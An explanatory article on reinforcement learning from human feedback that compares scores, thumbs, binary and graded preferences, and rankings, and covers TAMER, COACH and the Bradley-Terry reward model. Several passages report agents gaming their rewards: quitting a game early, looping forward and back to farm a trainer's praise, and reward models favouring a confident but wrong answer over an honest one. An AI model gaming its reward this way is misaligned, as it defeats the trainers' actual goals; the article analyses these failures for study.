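# Relative and absolute human feedback in reinforcement learning, and why binary preferences became the standard

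## What is the difference between relative and absolute feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as answering a question helpfully. Absolute feedback is a judgement of one output on its own, such as a score from 1 to 7 or a thumbs up. Relative feedback is a comparison between outputs, such as "A is better than B" or a ranking of several. Developers of language models have mostly trained on relative feedback, usually in the form of binary preferences, which record only which of two outputs the judge preferred.

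### How judgements become training

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number for how well the step went. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the rewards along it add up to the return,

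R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training adjusts the policy so that the average return goes up.

The thermostat's reward is easy to write in one line, but a reward for a household robot or a chatbot is harder to write, and a slightly wrong one can teach entirely the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that learned to quit a game early because they lost points by playing on. RLHF therefore replaces the hand-written reward with a reward model, a learned function that gives an output a number meant to predict human judgement.

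The usual method is to collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the system against the reward model. The best-known example is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 labellers for the project. It first trained GPT-3, a language model that only continued text, to imitate example answers the labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which of two answers they would prefer. In the last stage, which used no human labels, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher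 scores.

When reinforcement learning is applied to a language model, the policy is the model, the state is the prompt, and the whole answer usually counts as a single action. A trajectory is then one step long, so discounting has no effect. Developers also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. As Lambert explains, the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimizing too hard for its scores makes the policy's answers worse. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so its output is absolute even when every human judgement behind it was relative.

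### One prompt and two answers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a test item that makes the formats easy to compare. A user asks how US presidents are elected. Answer A apologises, admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. Answer B explains the Electoral College at some length and cites a government website, but says that there are 270 electors in total and that a candidate needs 250 to win. The real figures are 538 and 270. The Anthropic researchers count A as the better answer because it is honest, but their own reward models strongly favoured B.

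Suppose that a judge who knows the figures looks at this pair. The marks that follow are hypothetical; the formats are real.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the judge might give A a 3 and B a 1. Each answer then has its own score, and both scores are low. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers for InstructGPT score each answer on this scale and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or made up facts. These yes-or-no labels are absolute feedback too, and a label for made-up facts would record what is wrong with B, which the score alone doesn't show.

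With a thumbs up or down, the judge would probably reject both answers, since neither helps the user much. The ratings would record that both failed, but not the difference between A and B. Many chat products collect thumbs from their users. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a taxonomy of the ways people can instruct a learning system, points out that these users choose when to click, so a thumb tends to mark a very good or very bad answer.

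Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer, a binary preference shows that A is better than B, but not that both are poor. The record would still be "A over B" if A were a flawless account of the Electoral College. For this reason, Lambert warns that the "chosen" answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. Some interfaces add a third option for a tie.

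A graded preference also records how strongly the judge prefers one response. The judge might mark A as "much better" because B would mislead the user. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A through a tie to a strong preference for B, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the judge has to choose. Anthropic's interface collected preference strengths, but Bai and colleagues used them only to drop the pairs with the weakest preferences. They treated the remaining preferences as binary and weighted them equally.

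Suppose the judge also sees two more answers, C, a correct and clear explanation, and D, a correct but rambling one, and ranks the four C, D, A, B. This ranking contains six binary preferences, one for each pair, and in general a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 of them. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. This saves time partly because the judge has to understand the prompt only once. Unlike the single pair, the ranking also shows that A is weak compared with the others in this group, though it would have come first in a group of worse answers.

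In the least familiar format, people put a price on the improvement from one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people how much they would pay to get one answer instead of another. The judge might offer two dollars to have A instead of B, and six dollars to have C instead of A. The improvement from A to C is then worth three times the improvement from B to A. No other record in the example supports this kind of comparison.

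### Number of outputs, fineness and size

People who contrast "ratings" with "preferences" tend to treat three separate questions as one: how many outputs the judge sees at once, how many answers the judge can choose from, and whether the size of the difference between those answers is meaningful.

| Format | Outputs judged together | Possible answers | Do differences have a size? |
|---|---|---|---|
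| Score from 1 to 7 | One | 7 | Only if all steps are equal |
| Thumbs up or down | One | 2 | No |
| Binary preference | Two | 2 | No |
| Graded preference, eight points | Two | 8 | Only a rough order of sizes |
| Ranking of four | Four | 24 | No |
| Price on an improvement | Two | Any amount | Yes |

Feedback is absolute when a person judges a single output and relative when they compare several. Kaufmann and colleagues call the number of outputs arity and see drawbacks to both kinds of feedback. A person judging a single output has nothing to compare it with, so they must keep a consistent standard in mind from one output to the next. Judging several outputs takes more reading, and the outputs must be comparable. Two answers to the same prompt are comparable, but two runs of a robot that started in different rooms may not be.

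The boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests, since anyone who scores forty answers in a row will compare the fortieth with the earlier ones. Metz and colleagues concede that all feedback in a sequence could count as relative, but they reserve the term for feedback in which the judge explicitly contrasts examples in the same context. This is a sensible distinction, but it means that "absolute" describes what the judge is asked to do, and the judge may still be comparing answers mentally.

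The term RLHF now covers both relative and absolute feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it originally meant the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning, the method it grew out of, which uses comparisons between behaviours instead of a numerical reward from the environment. They use the term for any method in which human feedback defines the goal, whether the feedback is a score, a comparison, a correction or a comment.

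Whether feedback is relative or absolute doesn't determine how many values it can take. A thumbs up is absolute and a binary preference is relative, but both have two possible values. An eight-point graded preference, which is relative, is finer than a seven-point score, which is absolute. The word "binary" can cause confusion here, because Kaufmann and colleagues use it for comparisons of two outputs, while Metz and colleagues use it for any feedback with two possible answers. A binary preference fits both definitions. A thumbs up fits only the second, because it rates a single output, and a graded preference fits only the first, because it allows more than two answers.

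Ordinal data give only an order, while cardinal data also show how large the differences are. A numerical scale can still be ordinal, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7, and two judges may not mean the same thing by a 5. Adding more points does not solve this, since the steps on a scale from 1 to 100 can also be uneven. Whitfill and Slocum apply a strict test, which requires an improvement of 5 to be worth exactly as much as five improvements of 1. They argue that ordinary rating scales fail this test and that money passes, provided that an extra dollar is worth the same to the judge whatever the amount. Graded preferences fall between ordinal and cardinal data, because "much better" marks a larger gap than "slightly better", but nobody has defined how many slight improvements equal a great one.

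A price on an improvement is therefore both relative and cardinal, so "relative" does not mean the same as "ordinal", though the two are easily confused. The formal definition of relative feedback in Metz and colleagues excludes such a price because it allows only three values (greater, less or equal). Absolute feedback need not be rich either, since a thumbs up judges a single output and is as coarse as feedback can be.

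The size of reward differences matters because reinforcement learning works with averages. Suppose that a change to the policy raises the reward on one prompt by 5 and lowers it on three others by 1 each. The average goes up, so training favours the change. Whether the gain actually outweighs the three losses can't be determined from the order of the answers on each prompt. The reward model therefore has to produce numbers that can be averaged, whatever kind of label people gave. With binary preferences, the size of those numbers comes from a statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the gap between two outputs' hidden scores to the probability that people prefer one to the other.

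### Why the standard choice is puzzling

A score seems to contain more information than a choice. Two scores from 1 to 7 have 49 possible combinations, while a binary preference has only two possible outcomes. Developers can also turn scores into preferences, as Lambert describes, by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one, but they can't recover two scores from one preference. Binary preferences still became so standard that, as Metz and colleagues observe, RLHF is often taken to mean "RL from human *preferences*". The InstructGPT and Anthropic teams both trained their reward models on which answer won, even though InstructGPT's labelling tool collected scores as well as rankings and Anthropic's recorded how strong each preference was.

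## Why was it hard to train agents on scores given while they act?

Researchers trained agents on absolute feedback well before comparisons became the standard. In interactive shaping, a person watches an agent act and sends it positive or negative signals, for instance by pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad". The idea comes from animal training, in which a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour. People teach dogs complicated tasks this way, so it seemed reasonable that someone who can't program could teach a robot with the same few signals.

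Trainers' scores were hard to interpret. An agent that treats "good" as a reward to collect will behave differently from one that treats it as a judgment of its last action, and trainers often meant neither.

### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will say

The best-known early method is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, which Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, tried out on the computer game Tetris. The agent learns to predict the trainer's signal and then does whatever it expects the trainer to like most. A more general version, from Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, repeats four steps:

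1. For every action *a* available in the current state *s*, the agent predicts the trainer's signal, Ĥ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest prediction.
2. The trainer may respond with a signal *h*. If the trainer does nothing, the agent learns nothing from that step, because the trainer may be distracted or already satisfied.
3. The agent spreads the signal over its recent actions, since people take a moment to react.
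4. The agent compares *h* with what it had predicted and adjusts its prediction model to make the error smaller.

Spreading the signal matters most when the agent acts quickly. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assume that a trainer takes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. An action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for the trainer to have reacted to it. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

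The prediction model is a regression. The agent describes each action in its state by a list of numbers, or features, and predicts the signal as a weighted sum of them. If F is the average of the recent features, weighted by credit, the weights w change by

w ← w + α (h − w·F) F

where α is a small step size. A signal higher than predicted raises the predictions for similar actions in similar states, and a lower one reduces them.

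The agent considers only the next signal, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone justify this by saying that the trainer has already thought ahead. A person who praises the placement of a Tetris piece has considered what it makes possible later, so the agent doesn't have to work that out from a score that arrives much later.

Shaping was quick and easy to use, but the agents stopped improving early. Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents, telling them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the quickest earlier program in the comparison cleared 5 at that point and needed 120 games to reach 50. The best programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, the shaped agents beat a standard reinforcement-learning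 algorithm for the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned version caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Why praise makes a poor reward

A simpler approach, which has sometimes worked, is to feed the trainer's signals into an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as rewards. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, describes a system that treated the trainer's signals as rewards of +0.5 or −0.5. The system learned useful behaviour when the trainer was consistent, but its performance got worse when the trainer was inconsistent.

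An agent that maximises total praise may get more of it by not finishing the task. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) explains that people tend to praise more than they scold, and that agents can exploit this imbalance.

Take a hypothetical robot that stands five steps from a door. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and nothing for a step back, and the session ends when the robot arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the door earns

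1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 ≈ 4.1

If the robot instead steps forward and back for ever, it earns +1 on every second step:

1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

The robot therefore learns to keep stepping forward and back. Mild scolding doesn't fix this, because the loop still earns about 4.3 when each step back scores −0.2. The trainer would have to scold about as hard as they praise. With −1 for each step back, the loop earns only 0.5.

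TAMER agents avoid this trap because they look only one step ahead, and a step towards the door always has the higher predicted signal. Poole and Lee describe a later version, VI-TAMER, which plans ahead using the predicted signals. It coped better than the short-sighted version when the researchers changed the layout of a grid world, but it also began to exploit the praise. The researchers fixed this by making the task continue after the agent reached the goal. In the example, if someone put the robot straight back at its starting point each time it reached the door, walking to the door would earn +1 on every step, worth 10 in total, and the loop would no longer be the better option.

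### The virtual dog experiment

Both approaches assume that a trainer will give roughly the same signal whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state. Knox and Stone already doubted this because they expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. They called the human signal a "moving target" but had not tested the idea. Their Tetris trainers gave far less feedback after the third game, even though the games were about as long as before. Either rising standards or boredom could explain the drop.

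MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) ran a cleaner test in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. After every step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50 and always started at the midpoint, marked "Do Nothing". Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats.

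The researchers told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. Each trainer then watched three walks from the same starting point. In the first two, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all the trainers saw an identical first step. Their scores for that step were:

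| The dog's first two walks | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if their dog had been behaving badly before it, and to punish it otherwise. The slider was meant for rating a single step in absolute terms, but people rated the step relative to the dog's earlier behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because it depends on the agent's current policy as well as on the action.

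The evidence is stronger for a change of sign than for a finely graded comparison. The scores after bad walks differed clearly from those in the other two groups, but the difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant. It was also the opposite of what a comparison with past walks would predict, since a detour should be more disappointing from a dog that knows the short route. Telling people in advance how good their dog was may also have encouraged them to judge it by its own record, though anyone who trains an agent over several sessions will have seen its record too.

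### The advantage function

Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves like these scores. The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy π. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

The advantage is the difference between them:

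A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's choice here doesn't affect how well it acts later. A poor agent nearly always takes the worst action, so V is close to 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. A good agent nearly always takes the best action, so V is close to 10 and the same middle action has an advantage of about −5.

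| The agent's usual action | V | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middle | Advantage of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (value 0) | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middle (value 5) | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best (value 10) | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer who scores by advantage will praise the middle action while it is an improvement, stop praising it once it becomes a habit, and punish it after the agent has learned something better. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers work in much the same way. Letting praise fade also saves effort, since the trainer can stop responding to what the agent already does well.

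Interpreting feedback as an advantage only roughly fits the dog experiment. When an alright dog takes the alright route again, the advantage of its first step should be about zero, but trainers gave it −18.3 on average. They seem to have judged the dog partly by its past behavior and partly by the route they wanted. The advantage is still the preferred interpretation. A review by Bahrpeyma (2026), *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also concludes that human feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward, though largely based on the same experiment.

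### COACH: putting the trainer in the algorithm

If trainers report advantages, an agent can use their signals without learning to predict them. MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea.

The derivation starts from a standard result about policies that depend on adjustable parameters θ. To increase the expected return ρ, an agent should change θ in the direction

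∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

where d(s) reflects how often the agent visits state *s*, and ∇π(a|s) is the change in θ that would most quickly make action *a* more likely. The probabilities of all the actions in a state always add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the terms ∇π(a|s) sum to zero. Subtracting V(s) from every action value therefore leaves the total unchanged, and the advantage can stand in for Q.

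The agent doesn't need to compute the whole sum, because it samples states and actions simply by acting. Since it takes common actions more often, it divides by the probability of the action it took:

θ ← θ + α · [∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)] · A(s, a)

In an actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, estimates the advantage, A(s, a). COACH has no learned critic and uses the trainer's signal *f* in place of A(s, a). A positive signal therefore makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and no signal leaves the policy unchanged.

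MacGlashan and colleagues show that the agent will reach a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, under two conditions. The agent must learn from states and actions it encounters under its current policy, and the trainer's signal must equal, on average, the action value minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. The advantage and the action value itself both meet the second condition. Real trainers can't see the agent's policy, so they can only estimate the advantage from what they have watched it do.

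The result is less reassuring if trainers give other kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered two: the immediate reward for each step, and a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches what the trainer wanted. In both cases the original COACH may settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor. In one of their examples, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. Left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but a COACH agent will prefer left whatever the discount factor is.

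Shah and colleagues prove that their corrected version, E-COACH, which gives later steps less weight, converges under all three kinds of feedback if the trainer sticks to one kind. Zhang and colleagues describe trainers who mostly reward, trainers who mostly punish and trainers who hardly respond. A trainer's silence can also mean approval or disapproval, depending on the instructions the trainer received.

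### Training a robot in two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose one of five actions: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right, or do nothing. The trainer sent signals of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the algorithm applied each signal to the robot's action 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. For +1 and −1, the weight halved in less than half a second. For +4, it decreased so slowly that one press could reinforce everything the robot had done in the session.

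The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes: following a pink ball, hiding from it, keeping a set distance from it, moving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and driving to the cylinder. For the last, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

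With TAMER, the robot learned the three behaviours that involved only the ball but failed at the other two, and it tended to lose earlier behaviours as it learned new ones. In one demonstration, praise made the robot abandon the right behaviour. The trainer first taught it to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick presses that added up to a large signal, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

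Praise can make a TAMER agent less likely to repeat an action, because the agent treats each signal as the correct score for that action. Suppose earlier feedback had taught it to expect 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A single +1 for staying would lower the expected score for staying, and if that score fell below 3, the agent would choose to move. A COACH agent doesn't treat the signal as a target score, so any positive signal makes staying more likely.

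This shows well why the interpretation of a signal matters, but it is a weak comparison of the two algorithms. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and used the training strategies it was designed to support. The researchers had also hand-designed the robot's image features around the ball and the cylinder.

### The trainer has to be there

Deep neural networks later removed the need for hand-built features. In Deep TAMER, a 2018 extension, a network predicts the trainer's signal from raw images. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER agents outperformed human experts at the Atari game Bowling within 15 minutes of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH in the same way. Deep COACH agents learned tasks in the 3D game Minecraft from raw pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of live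 feedback. Both methods trained a network to compress images before the trainer gave any feedback, and both stored feedback so the agent could learn from it more than once.

In theory, a Deep COACH agent should choose its actions at random, with the probabilities given by its policy. Arumugam and colleagues had it always take the most likely action instead, because human trainers found a randomly varying agent hard to judge.

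None of this removed the main practical limit, which is that a person has to watch while the agent learns. After the trainer leaves, a TAMER agent can keep acting on its predictions but learns nothing new about what the trainer wants, and a COACH agent stops learning altogether. Arumugam and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning from comparisons of short clips, introduced by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, can take millions of agent steps. A million steps would take over nine hours at the TurtleBot's pace, and more than eleven days at the Minecraft agent's pace of roughly one step per second. Nobody can supervise an agent continuously for that long. With clips, people can judge a small sample of the behaviour whenever it suits them, while the agent keeps training on a learned reward.

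For small tasks, however, shaping has advantages. The agent learns in minutes, and the trainer can see the effect of each signal and adjust their feedback if they want different behaviour. They only need to recognise good behaviour, so they can train an agent to do things they couldn't do themselves. If programmers can also write a reward, it can make up for the limited performance agents reach through shaping alone. Poole and Lee report that agents using TAMER with a coded reward reached better final performance than the standard algorithm in Mountain Car and a pole-balancing task.

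Live feedback also lets a trainer judge a single action. If a robot approaches a table correctly and then knocks over a glass, the trainer can praise the approach and punish the knock. Someone comparing two clips gives one judgement on the whole sequence by choosing the clip without the accident, so the learning system needs many such choices to work out that knocking over the glass was the problem.

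## How does a choice between two outputs become a reward?

A person who picks the better of two clips gives the learning system one bit of information, but reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise. RLHF usually gets that number from Bradley-Terry, a statistical model from 1952. Earlier researchers tried several other ways of learning from comparisons, some of which used no reward.

### Before deep networks

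The early work dealt with tasks whose rewards nobody could sensibly write down. In one simulation of cancer treatment, the designers gave a patient's death a reward of −60. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) points out that any such figure is arbitrary and that an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms. In work on swarms of small robots, the goal describes the whole swarm. An expert may not know what any one robot should do, and so can't demonstrate it, but can still tell which of two attempts went better.

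Wirth and colleagues sort the methods by what the system learns from the comparisons. It can learn a utility (a hidden score for each behaviour), a policy, or a model that predicts which option people will prefer.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, learned a utility. Their robot shows the expert a policy, and the expert ranks it against the earlier ones. The algorithm fits a utility to all the rankings so far and generates new candidate policies. It then picks one to show next, favouring a high estimated utility and behaviour unlike anything the expert has seen. To describe behaviour without any expert knowledge, it groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the fraction of time, uᵢ, that the robot spends in each. The utility is a weighted sum of these fractions:

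U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

For every pair of policies, the algorithm looks for small weights that make the better policy's utility exceed the worse one's by at least 1. When the gap is smaller than 1, it adds a penalty of 1 − gap.

A follow-up paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), had the expert compare each new attempt only with the best one so far, and chose attempts for which the expert's answer would be most useful. On the cancer simulation and Mountain Car, this method took about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning took only two rounds on the first task and about seven on the second, but it needed a good demonstration to start from.

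Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* learns a policy directly. The system keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies. It shows the expert two short runs, usually 10 steps long, from the same starting state, and assumes the expert will tend to prefer the run closer to what the target policy would have done. Each answer makes some policies more probable and others less. In Mountain Car, the system learned as much from 50 well-chosen questions as from more than 500 random ones, though careful choice helped only slightly in two of the other three tasks. The method needs a measure of the distance between two runs, which Wirth and colleagues consider hard to define in many domains.

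A third method from the same period, preference-based approximate policy iteration, learns to predict preferences between actions. At each sampled state, the agent tries every available action and then follows its current policy, which gives a set of runs to compare. For each pair of actions, a classifier learns to predict which is better in a given state. The agent takes the action that the classifiers most often predict to be better, without computing how good it is. This is practical with five actions, which need 10 classifiers, but a language model that chooses among 50,000 word fragments would need more than a billion.

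A utility can score new behaviour without further questions to the expert, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it. RLHF inherited this approach. The early experiments showed that a few dozen comparisons can provide enough information to learn a simple task, but they didn't test whether people can supply that information, because the "expert" in both APRIL and the study by Wilson and colleagues was a program.

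### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength, u, and assumes that people choose options in proportion to their strengths:

P(A over B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, people choose A three times out of four. Writing each strength as u = eʳ, where r can be any number, and dividing the top and bottom by u(A) gives

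P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ is the logistic, or sigmoid, curve, which turns any number into a probability. In RLHF, r is the reward. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same formula, on a different scale, to predict results from players' ratings.

The formula also follows from a story about disagreement between judges. Suppose every answer has a true reward, but each judge adds a personal bias b to it, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out. A judge chooses A when

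r(A) + b(A) > r(B) + b(B)

which is the same as b(B) − b(A) < r(A) − r(B). If the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution, the probability of this is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). If the difference follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's model from 1927, which has a very similar curve. Sun and colleagues put the preference for the logistic version down to a better fit with data and easier mathematics.

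To fit a reward model, developers look for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, they minimise the cross-entropy loss

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability of that choice is σ(1) = 0.731 and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the judge had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.313.

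| Chosen minus rejected reward | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

Training widens the gap between the two outputs' scores in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the human's choice, so pairs the model gets wrong have more influence than pairs it gets right. The margin penalty of Akrour and colleagues, by contrast, has no effect once the gap reaches 1.

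The model is classically used with few players and many games. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing language models. It had 1.7 million votes on 130 language models, or more than 26,000 comparisons per model, which is enough to estimate each one's strength directly. In the data used to train reward models, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for each answer.

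Reward models avoid this problem by computing the score from the text. One comparison then changes the scores of all similar answers, including those nobody has judged. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained this way converges on the true choice probabilities as the data grow, provided rewards vary smoothly with the features and training comes close to the best possible fit.

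### A reward with no zero point

Adding 5 to both rewards in the example changes them from 2 and 1 to 7 and 6. The gap is still 1, so the probability remains 0.731 and the loss 0.313. The comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so a positive reward doesn't mean an answer is good.

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. When judges only compare answers to the same prompt x, adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every answer to that prompt leaves the loss unchanged:

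(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Suppose a reward model gives a recipe a 4 and a piece of legal advice a 2. These scores don't show that the recipe answers its question better than the legal advice answers its own. The network's scores for each prompt include some offset, a constant shared by all answers to that prompt, and the comparisons don't determine its value.

The missing zero is mostly harmless for reinforcement learning, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. COACH could replace action values with advantages for the same reason. The missing zero does matter to someone who wants to use a score by itself, for example to withhold an answer when even the best candidate is poor. Comparing answers to different prompts could determine the offsets between prompts, and Sun and colleagues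 argue that restricting judges to a single prompt has no inherent advantage for reward modelling.

The scale of the reward, unlike its zero point, affects the loss. Doubling the rewards to 4 and 2 raises the predicted probability of choosing A from 0.731 to 0.881. The best gap depends on how often people make each choice. If they choose A three times out of four, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If everyone always chooses A, a wider gap always lowers the loss, and only the limits of the network or an added penalty keep the gap finite. The size of a reward difference therefore measures how predictable the choice is, which may or may not reveal how strongly people feel.

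### Rankings and ties

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Akrour and colleagues had split rankings the same way in 2011.

The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If a judge ranks C above D and D above A, then C must also be above A, so the third pair adds no information. The six pairs from four answers would have 64 possible results if they were independent, but four answers have only 24 possible orders. A ranking of four therefore holds at most 4.6 bits of information, and a ranking of nine, which produces 36 pairs, holds at most 18.5. A judge who misreads D may also misplace it relative to all three other answers. A reward model trained as if the pairs were independent will be too confident.

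The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a whole. It assumes that the judge picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on, each time in proportion to strength. The probability of the order C, D, A, B is

[u(C) / (u(C) + u(D) + u(A) + u(B))] × [u(D) / (u(D) + u(A) + u(B))] × [u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))]

With strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the Plackett-Luce model gives the ranking a probability of 8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.20. Multiplying the six Bradley-Terry probabilities gives about 0.17. This is lower because the pairwise model also assigns some probability to circular results, such as C over D, D over A and A over C, which no ranking can contain. With only two answers, the two models are the same.

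The basic Bradley-Terry model has no room for ties. Developers can drop tied pairs, but this throws away the information that the answers were close. Alternatively, they can count a tie as half a win for each side. Wirth and colleagues describe an early method that did this, assigning each option a probability of 0.5. In the cross-entropy loss, a half-win each way gives

loss = −½ ln σ(gap) − ½ ln σ(−gap)

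The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.693, when the gap between the two rewards is zero, and it rises to 0.813 when the gap is 1. Training on a tie therefore moves the two rewards closer together. Forcing judges to choose has the same effect on average if they choose at random, but it adds noise. Statisticians have extended the model to give ties their own probability.

Splitting the win between two outputs produces the same record whether a judge finds them equally good or can't compare them. For example, one judge may find two cancer treatments equally good, while another may be unable to weigh a smaller tumour against worse side effects.

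### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons directly.

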